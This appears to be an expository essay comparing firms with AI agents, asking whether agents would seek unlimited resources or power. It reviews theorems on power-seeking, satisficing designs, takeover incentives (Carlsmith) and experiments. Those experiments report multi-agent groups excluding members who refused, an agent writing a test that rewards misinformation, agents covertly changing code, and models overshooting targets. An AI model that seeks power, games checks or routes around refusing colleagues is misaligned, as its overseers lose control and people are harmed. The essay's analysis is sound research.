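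A maximizer has no such limit, because it may always choose the rarest plan on the list. *When to use quantilization* explains that if designers cap how much more likely an agent can make any action than it is under the base distribution, quantilizing achieves the goal as well as that cap allows. An agent with q equal to 1 imitates the managers.

The guarantee depends on how safe the managers' own choices are, and it weakens with repetition. After 100 independent choices with a risk of one in 1,000 each, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 percent. A quantilizer limits how often an agent does something extreme, but it could still keep growing steadily if ordinary managers would, since it has no set amount at which it stops. If its base distribution gave every possible outcome equal probability, it would show the same tendencies as the randomly choosing satisficer in Pac-Man.

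### From most goals to actual agents

Bostrom and Omohundro infer what agents will pursue from what is useful to them, and Thorstad thinks this inference needs its own defense. His more detailed objections concern a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues, which showed that for most goals the best course is to keep options open. Turner and colleagues took this as a reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown, because an agent that has been switched off can reach no further states.

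Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states that the agent can move between but never leave. With enough of these states, the theorem implies that most goals favor entering Dreamland. If agents would do this, designers have an easy way to make them safe. But if agents would recognize that the Dreamland states are much the same, counting states is a poor guide to what they will do.

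The same objection seems to apply to the later theorem. If being caught in Pac-Man led to a choice of five tombstones, five of the seven outcomes would involve being caught, and most rearrangements would favor getting caught.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging goals shows much about real agents. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible person who would rather rob her, but Thorstad does not think he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more criminal rearrangements without making him any more likely to be a criminal. If he is right, the goals an artificial agent is likely to have depend on its training, which the theorem does not model. This is a strong objection to reading "most goals" as "most agents", but it gives no reason to be confident that training will produce good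 goals.

Gallow found that agents with random desires are biased toward keeping their options open, among other biases. But Gallow denies that we should think such an agent more likely than not to acquire resources. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. The conclusion depends heavily on which choices the model includes. Money is useful mainly for what it lets someone do later, so a model of a single choice will miss most of its value.

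Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models choices that lead to further choices. An agent has more power in a position that lets it bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that we know almost nothing about its goals, except that it is not indifferent between all outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it. Survival meets the first condition, because a dead agent can bring about only one lottery. Money, energy and computing power come close to meeting the second, though Tarsney admits that this requires considerable idealization.

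Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases the theory often gives no answer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 25 percent, leaving the rest at about 8 percent each. An agent satisfied with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is certain to succeed, to the second, where its chance is about 92 percent. An agent satisfied with only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 25 percent instead of 11 percent. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what both kinds of agent would choose. Limited goals are often easy to satisfy, which makes the power to prevent disasters more attractive than the power to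 achieve something rare.

Tarsney finds the thesis more predictive when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, because someone who can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any goal. This applies to limited goals too, but an agent with a limited goal would accept less risk. Suppose an attempt to seize absolute power would guarantee the 1,200 if it succeeded and make it impossible if it failed. The risk minimizer already has a 95 percent chance of reaching 1,200, so it would try only if success were more than 95 percent likely. An agent that cared about every unit of profit would try at any chance above 0.12 percent if it expected 1,200 without the attempt and a million with absolute power. A limited goal therefore removes most of the reason to attempt a risky seizure of power, but an agent could still have reason to attempt a safe one.

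The result does not cover the threshold agent, which is not an expected utility maximizer. Tarsney calls the maximizing assumption substantive and is skeptical of the argument that agents must maximize to avoid exploitation. Also, one agent's power does not always reduce another's. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends ordering pizza are all so deferential that any of them could choose the toppings, which gives each of them absolute power over the order. Agents that want different things and do not give way would have to compete for power.

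### Goals with a ceiling

A goal of "at least 1,200" sets a minimum but no maximum. Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) design agents whose goals can include both in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. They replace the usual score with an "aspiration set", a range of acceptable average results on one or more measures. A shopper, for example, might aim for ten apples or oranges in total, at no more than one euro each. The agent does not add the measures together, and more of any of them need not be better.

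For the example firm, the set could be an average profit of 1,200 to 1,300 and average spending on production of no more than 600. At each step the agent may start from any action it likes, such as making 40 units, which earns 1,600 and costs 800. Because this is outside the set, the agent pairs it with an action that pulls the other way, such as making 10 units, which earns 700 and costs 200. It then picks between them at random, with probabilities that bring the averages inside the set. If it makes 40 units two-thirds of the time, it earns 1,300 and spends 600 on average. (The full method handles more actions and passes an updated aspiration on to the next step.)

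A third of the time, this agent earns only 700. An agent that only has to meet its aspiration on average can have bad years and also rare, enormous successes, like the gamble on ten million paperclips. Dima and colleagues suggest further criteria for choosing among the acceptable actions, such as preferring less variable results, staying close to what a human would do, and avoiding positions from which the agent could cause disorder in its surroundings, which they loosely relate to power-seeking. They advise against maximizing any of these criteria, since that could bring back the problem they are trying to avoid.

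In this design, an agent that starts out wanting "at least" some amount can end up with a ceiling, because the range it aims for may shrink until its upper end is below the best result still possible. Dima and colleagues therefore expect it to avoid maximizing in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

They prove that the agent meets any achievable aspiration if it knows the probability of every result of every action and its world has finitely many states, none of which can recur. Their numerical tests mainly measure how much computation the method needs. In randomly generated decision problems with two actions at each step, the computation needed to find suitable reference plans seemed to grow in proportion to the number of measures. Preliminary experiments with a single measure suggest that an agent could learn such plans without knowing the probabilities in advance. None of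 these tests checked whether an agent would hold back when it had an opportunity to gather resources.

An agent that has to learn what is achievable may also receive an impossible target. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple learning rule that behaves differently depending on whether it has reached its satisfaction level. When that level is too high, the learner keeps exploring. The example firm's managers would be in the same position if their profit target were above 1,600.

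A ceiling on spending limits acquisition more directly than a ceiling on profit, but it covers only spending that the designers measure. An agent with a budget of 600 could meet its aspiration and still set up a second agent with no spending limit, unless the second agent's spending counts toward the 600.

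## Whether AI systems share the features that limit firms

The designers of an artificial agent have to build in any ceiling they want it to have. Firms have restraints that nobody planned. Their managers run out of time, their members object, their departments pull in different directions, orders change on the way down the hierarchy, and past results shape what people regard as enough. The fourth premise of the argument against unbounded acquisition, that what holds for firms also holds for artificial agents, is plausible only if AI systems have similar restraints.

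Those who think AI systems share the features that limit firms can point out that firms plan years ahead and outcompete rivals without maximizing any single quantity. Capable pursuit of goals evidently doesn't require it. Developers train AI systems on many tasks by many criteria, and often run them in groups with different roles, so a trained system might have many partial aims, as a firm does. Others argue that a firm's restraints come from its people, who get tired, quit and defend their own departments, and that software that can be copied and run faster might be just as capable without those restraints.

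### Attention and computing power

A manager's attention limits a firm because each manager has only so many hours. The Pricewatch sellers left their prices alone for about a week at a time, partly because checking the market took effort. Penrose thought firms could grow only as fast as new managers gained experience. Software weakens both limits because a system that runs one plant well can be copied, along with its experience, to run a second. Each copy needs computing power, but a firm can usually buy that faster than it can train a manager.

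No computer could examine all 10²⁴ sequences in Simon's chess example, and any agent in a complicated world has to stop searching somewhere. This is a good reason to expect AI systems to satisfice in Simon's sense. But this limit only explains why a particular search ends, and Simon expected people to raise their standards when search became easier.

AI agents sometimes stop early, though not because they have reached a target. *InferenceBench* (2026) tests agents on tuning the software that runs a language model (a system trained to predict text). In one run, an agent had a working server, a valid measure of performance and plenty of time left, but it ran no more experiments after one restart failed for lack of memory.

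*SimulCost* (2026) tests how well models choose settings for physics simulations, where finer settings use more computing. Some models accepted the first settings that gave a stable answer and missed others that needed less computing. Others chose settings far finer than the task required, and efficiency was lower on the tasks with the easiest targets. These models were bad at judging when a result was good enough, as a satisficer must. Developers have commercial reasons to fix both faults, so neither is a dependable limit.

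### Members who can refuse

The executives Barnard described needed the consent of people who could leave. A company that runs a hundred copies of a model can easily replace any copy that refuses a task. Models do refuse some tasks, so the question is whether a refusal stops the project.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the same model working alone and as a group of agents with different roles. In all twelve tasks, the most profitable answer was likely to be harmful. Ten were consulting assignments, such as raising a regional bank's profits, based on cases that American regulators had brought against companies. The consulting groups consisted of managers, specialists and interns that emailed one another. In the other two tasks, a software team built a news recommender and a policy for treating patients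 with possible sepsis.

With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. For the consulting tasks, ethics meant following principles that Anthropic had published for its models. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the groups' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents' work.

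Refusals account for only about 22 percent of the gap, which was still 2.27 points without them. When a single agent refused, there was no proposal, but when some agents in a group refused, the others stopped emailing them and carried on, so the final proposal was less likely to be a refusal. In the example firm, the most reluctant member set the upper limit because everyone had to accept the output, whereas these groups could go as far as their most willing members would.

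People also exclude colleagues who object, but an executive who ignores the production manager still needs someone to run the night shift. The remaining agents in these groups ran on the same model as the ones they excluded, so they could do the missing work themselves.

An AI system that ran a business would still need customers, suppliers, lenders and an electricity company. Such outsiders, whom Cyert and March counted as members of the coalition, could restrain an AI-run firm by refusing to deal with it, much as they can restrain any other firm, but only while the system needs things that other people control.

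### Departments with different aims

Departments in a firm conflict partly because their managers have budgets and careers to protect. AI agents can have different jobs without any such stake. Shen and colleagues found that agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed to harmful proposals without raising concerns, while agents with broader roles did raise them. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a test that rewarded recommending as much misinformation as possible and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced ranking method, but it approved the test without mentioning that the two conflicted. A human department head would probably have defended the method. The agents had the narrow viewpoints that Cyert and March described, but not the rivalry that makes departments check one another.

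A single AI system can also have several goals, even though it has no departments. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can keep to targets that have an upper limit. In the simplest game, a model had to keep a number within 10 of a target for 100 steps. At each step it chose how much to add, random changes then moved the number up or down, and the model lost points if the result was outside that range. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models released in 2024, played ten times each and largely succeeded.

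When both models had to control two independent numbers, they repeatedly pushed one far past its target, often after dozens of sensible steps. In one run, GPT-4o mini began increasing the amount it added by five units at almost every step. By step 99 it was adding 325 units, and the number was nearly 11,000 above its target of 100. The game gave one point for each unit added and took away ten for each unit above the target, so step 99 earned 325 points and lost about 110,000.

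In another game, models divided up to ten units a step between two stocks, and each extra unit in a stock was worth less than the one before. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first stock from step 11 onward and finished with 1,076 units there and 154 in the other. An even split would have earned about a third more under the game's formula, before counting the penalty for imbalance. A hint in the instructions that balance was necessary helped but did not prevent every failure.

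Firms with two goals tend to attend to them in turn, because someone complains about the neglected one. In these games the only sign of neglect was a falling score, which the models often ignored. However, Pihlakas and Kuriakose give examples of failures without reporting how often each happened, and they note that the models succeeded throughout some trials. Both models are also about two years old, so the experiment doesn't show how current models would do. It does show that stating a limit in the instructions doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within it.

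### Loss of control

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, gave a reason why a firm might stop growing even if its price never fell. Because human attention and communication are limited, each layer of managers gets only a fraction of what it intends from the layer below, and these fractions multiply. If each layer preserves 90 percent, about 66 percent of the top manager's intentions survive four layers.

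Suppose that each manager supervises five people and that everyone earns 50. A worker who does exactly what the top manager intends brings in 100, and a worker who does 90 percent of it brings in 90. (The numbers are invented.)

| Layers of managers | Workers | Total staff | Income | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 31 | 2,025 | 1,550 | 475 |
| 3 | 125 | 156 | 9,113 | 7,800 | 1,313 |
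| 4 | 625 | 781 | 41,006 | 39,050 | 1,956 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,906 | 184,528 | 195,300 | −10,772 |

The firm does best with four layers and 781 people. Loss of control stops it from growing further. The managers' pay would not, because the firm never needs more than about one manager for every four workers. The best size is very sensitive to how much control is lost at each layer. If each layer preserved 95 percent of control, the best size would be eight layers and about 488,000 people. At 99 percent it would be 46 layers, with more workers than could ever exist, so loss of control would not limit the firm in practice.

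AI agents might lose much less at each layer of a hierarchy than people do, because they can pass on instructions word for word and their owners can record every message. Recording may matter because, in an economic model by Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz, the height of a hierarchy sets no limit on a firm's size if employees can't tell when they are being monitored, but may set one if they can. An agent that can't tell which of its messages anyone will read is in the same position as employees who can't tell when they are being monitored.

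Some researchers think the problem lies in hierarchy itself. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, simulated a version of Williamson's model in which the quality of communication changes over time. They conjecture that every hierarchical organization eventually becomes uncontrollable and cannot recover. If they are right for reasons that don't depend on human weaknesses, a hierarchy of AI agents would have the same problem.

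Shen and colleagues found loss of control in their AI organizations. The manager agent split the task into parts, and constraints that it did not write into a part tended to disappear. In Williamson's model, lost instructions make the firm less profitable. But these groups mostly lost ethical restraint, and they got better business results than a single agent. Loss of control may therefore stop a human firm from growing but lead a group of AI agents to go further than its owners intended.

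The problem also depends on the model. The next table shows how much higher or lower groups scored on average than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Claude Opus 4.1 and its successor, Opus 4.5.

| Task | Business score, Opus 4.1 | Business score, Opus 4.5 | Ethics score, Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
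| News recommendation | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared on two kinds of task and was unchanged on the third. Shen and colleagues did not find a similar gap in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group, and groups running GPT-5-mini did worse business than single agents because they had trouble with basics such as formatting emails. The shape of the organization mattered little across 90 consulting groups of 3 to 16 agents. Hierarchies did slightly worse on both business and ethics, which is at most weak evidence of Williamson's effect. None of these tasks measured how many resources a group tried to acquire, so they bear on the question only indirectly.

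### Standards set by past results

A firm adjusts its profit target to its own results and those of its peers, but an AI system need not. If its designers set a profit target of 1,200 and nothing changes that goal, it will still aim for 1,200 after a good year or after a rival earns twice as much. It could therefore be more restrained than a firm, because its target would not rise. But it also would not lower a target it kept missing, as a firm does, so it might go on searching for ways to earn 1,200 in a market where no one could.

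The people who use AI systems will often set the targets. If a competitor overtakes a company, its managers will give their AI agents a higher target, and the agents will act on the managers' dissatisfaction. The ratchet in targets would then operate through the company, even if the AI system's own standards were modest.

Systems that set their own targets raise a different problem. In a study by Seungpil Lee and colleagues, language models playing slot machines went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta cite the study in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, a post about the same experiments as *BioBlue*.

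Past results may also affect these models without involving a target. One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer for the runaway behavior is that the models imitate the pattern of their own recent actions. Starbuck described organizations that continue an activity because it has become automatic, and a model that adds five units more each time may be doing something similar. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may favor maximizing as a default, but their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

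### Can a committee become a single maximizer?

If disagreement among members restrains a firm, it matters whether a group of AI agents would keep disagreeing. *Why Subagents?*, by the researcher John Wentworth, describes a committee in which each member can veto any change. The committee as a whole acts like one agent with incomplete preferences, meaning that it does not rank some pairs of options and keeps whichever it already has. Suppose finance wants profit, sales wants output, and both have a veto. The example firm would move from 30 units to 40, because both profit and output would rise. A firm already making 50 would stay there, because finance would veto any increase and sales would veto any cut.

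If a committee accepts only changes that leave no member worse off, nobody can exploit it by leading it through a cycle of changes. Wentworth argued that such a committee can represent any consistent incomplete preferences over a finite set of options. He gave financial markets as a real example of a system that is very hard to exploit but doesn't maximize anything.

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell withdrew part of this, arguing that the members would gain by signing a contract that turns them into a single maximizer. Their example is two people choosing a pizza, but the example firm can also illustrate the argument. Suppose plan A makes 45 units on an old machine that wastes 100, for a profit of 1,475. Plan B makes 50 units for 1,500, and plan C makes 55 units for 1,375. Finance and sales both prefer B to A, but they disagree about C. The firm is equally likely to start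 with A and have the option of switching to C, or to start with C and have the option of switching to B. Finance would veto the first switch, and sales would veto the second.

| Agreement before they know the case | Where the firm ends up | Average profit | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | A or C | 1,425 | 50 |
| Both give up their vetoes | C or B | 1,437.5 | 52.5 |
| Only finance keeps its veto | A or B | 1,487.5 | 47.5 |
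| Only sales keeps its veto | C | 1,375 | 55 |

If both give up their vetoes, both do better on average than if both keep them. When the two cases aren't equally likely, the members can get a similar gain by giving up a veto with some probability. Wentworth and Lorell argue that members keep gaining from such contracts until the committee has a complete ranking of its options, which makes it a utility maximizer. Their argument, which they present as an informal sketch, assumes, among other things, that the members expect the same opportunities and that the bargaining does not break down.

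The contract also has to hold once the members learn which case they are in, when one of them will wish it had kept its veto. Human firms handle this badly because their contracts leave so much open, but AI agents might handle it better. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) considers a player that sticks to a deal even when it would benefit from breaking it. Such a player can get others to agree to deals they would otherwise refuse if they can predict that it will comply, and AI agents may be able to predict this by simulating one another. This is probably the best reason to think that conflict would restrain groups of AI agents less than it restrains firms.

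In a reply, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen argues that an agent can avoid waste without a complete ranking. In the table, only the first agreement is worse for both members than another one, so an agent can reject it and choose any of the other three without ranking them. Petersen proves that an agent that compares whole plans this way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Some gaps in its preferences never close, even when it keeps meeting options it had not foreseen. One commenter on the paper objected that the agent still completes its preferences when it picks its plan. The objection has some merit, because an agent that has picked the third agreement will act from then on as if it cared mainly about profit, but it could have picked either of the other two acceptable agreements. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts Petersen's point and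 concludes that rational agents need not maximize expected utility.

The outcome of this dispute matters less for resource acquisition than it may seem. A committee that merges into one maximizer of profit and size still stops growing when extra size is no longer worth the lost profit. A committee that keeps its vetoes limits its growth only if some member objects to growing. If every agent in a group is a copy with the same aim, none has a reason to use a veto.

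### Corporations as runaway maximizers

Some writers think the comparison with firms should alarm us. In a 2017 essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that the machine in AI stories that pursues one goal whatever the damage behaves like a technology startup chasing market share. He concluded that Silicon Valley's fears about AI were a projection of its own business culture. The novelist Charles Stross, in a talk the same year, described corporations as slow artificial intelligences that need profit the way mammals need to breathe.

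If these writers are right, firms do not satisfice, so the second premise is false and the fourth would count in favor of unlimited acquisition. Much of the evidence on individual firms goes against them. American retail chains forgo millions of dollars a year by charging uniform prices, and many large companies pay out their surplus. Stross's comparison also fits the Carnegie account rather well, since people need enough air but do not try to breathe as much as possible.

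Their view is harder to dismiss for the companies they had in mind. Cyert and March studied a department store and two established can manufacturers, not young firms whose investors expect them to dominate a market. The companies that use AI agents most aggressively may well resemble the startups Chiang describes more than the department store.

### What an agent would need in order to seek power

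The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives three sets of conditions that an agent must meet before seizing power makes sense for it, and they apply to both firms and AI systems. The agent must make plans, act on them consistently, and consider plans that involve seizing power. It must care about results far enough in the future to leave time for gaining and using power. Its overall incentives must also favor the attempt, which Carlsmith assesses by comparing the agent's best ordinary option with its best attempt to seize power. The comparison depends on how good the ordinary option is, how much the agent wants what power would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get power, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

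Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system and then live on the run. In an illustration with invented values, her normal life is worth 5 to her, life on the run with the money is worth 8, and getting caught is worth −6. The lying and stealing subtract 2 whether or not she succeeds. With a 50 percent chance of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 − 2, or −1, so she stays honest. With a 99 percent chance it is worth about 5.9, so she steals the money, although her wishes haven't changed. If her normal life had been worth 6, she would have stayed honest even with a 99 percent chance of success.

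Firms meet some of these conditions easily. They plan, care about results, and in many cases look years ahead. They are weaker at acting consistently, because a coalition can reopen its own decisions. They also have little incentive to seize power, because governments, courts and rivals make an attempt likely to fail and harmful to the firm. Much of what limits firms is therefore external, which is close to Grace's explanation for why corporations haven't ended the world.

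Carlsmith thinks many existing AI agents already meet most of the conditions about planning and motivation, and that companies are building more of them because customers want software that can carry out long projects. He sees no strong commercial case for agents that care about the unlimited future. Many useful tasks end within hours or days, which leaves little time to gain power and use it, though helping a company grow over five years leaves more. Reports from 2026 describe agents that exceeded their instructions, including some that covertly changed code in Anthropic's simulations, but those agents did not need to want unlimited resources to do so.

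He is less sure about the incentives, even for superintelligent systems. The classic argument assumes an agent that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an agent would have little to fear from failure and could probably find a method it did not object to, so even a slight preference for control would be enough to motivate a takeover. A weaker system's choice would also depend on how satisfied it would be without taking over, how much it disliked the available methods, and how likely it was to fail. Human societies rely on both obstacles and motives when they make crimes hard to commit and teach children not to commit them.
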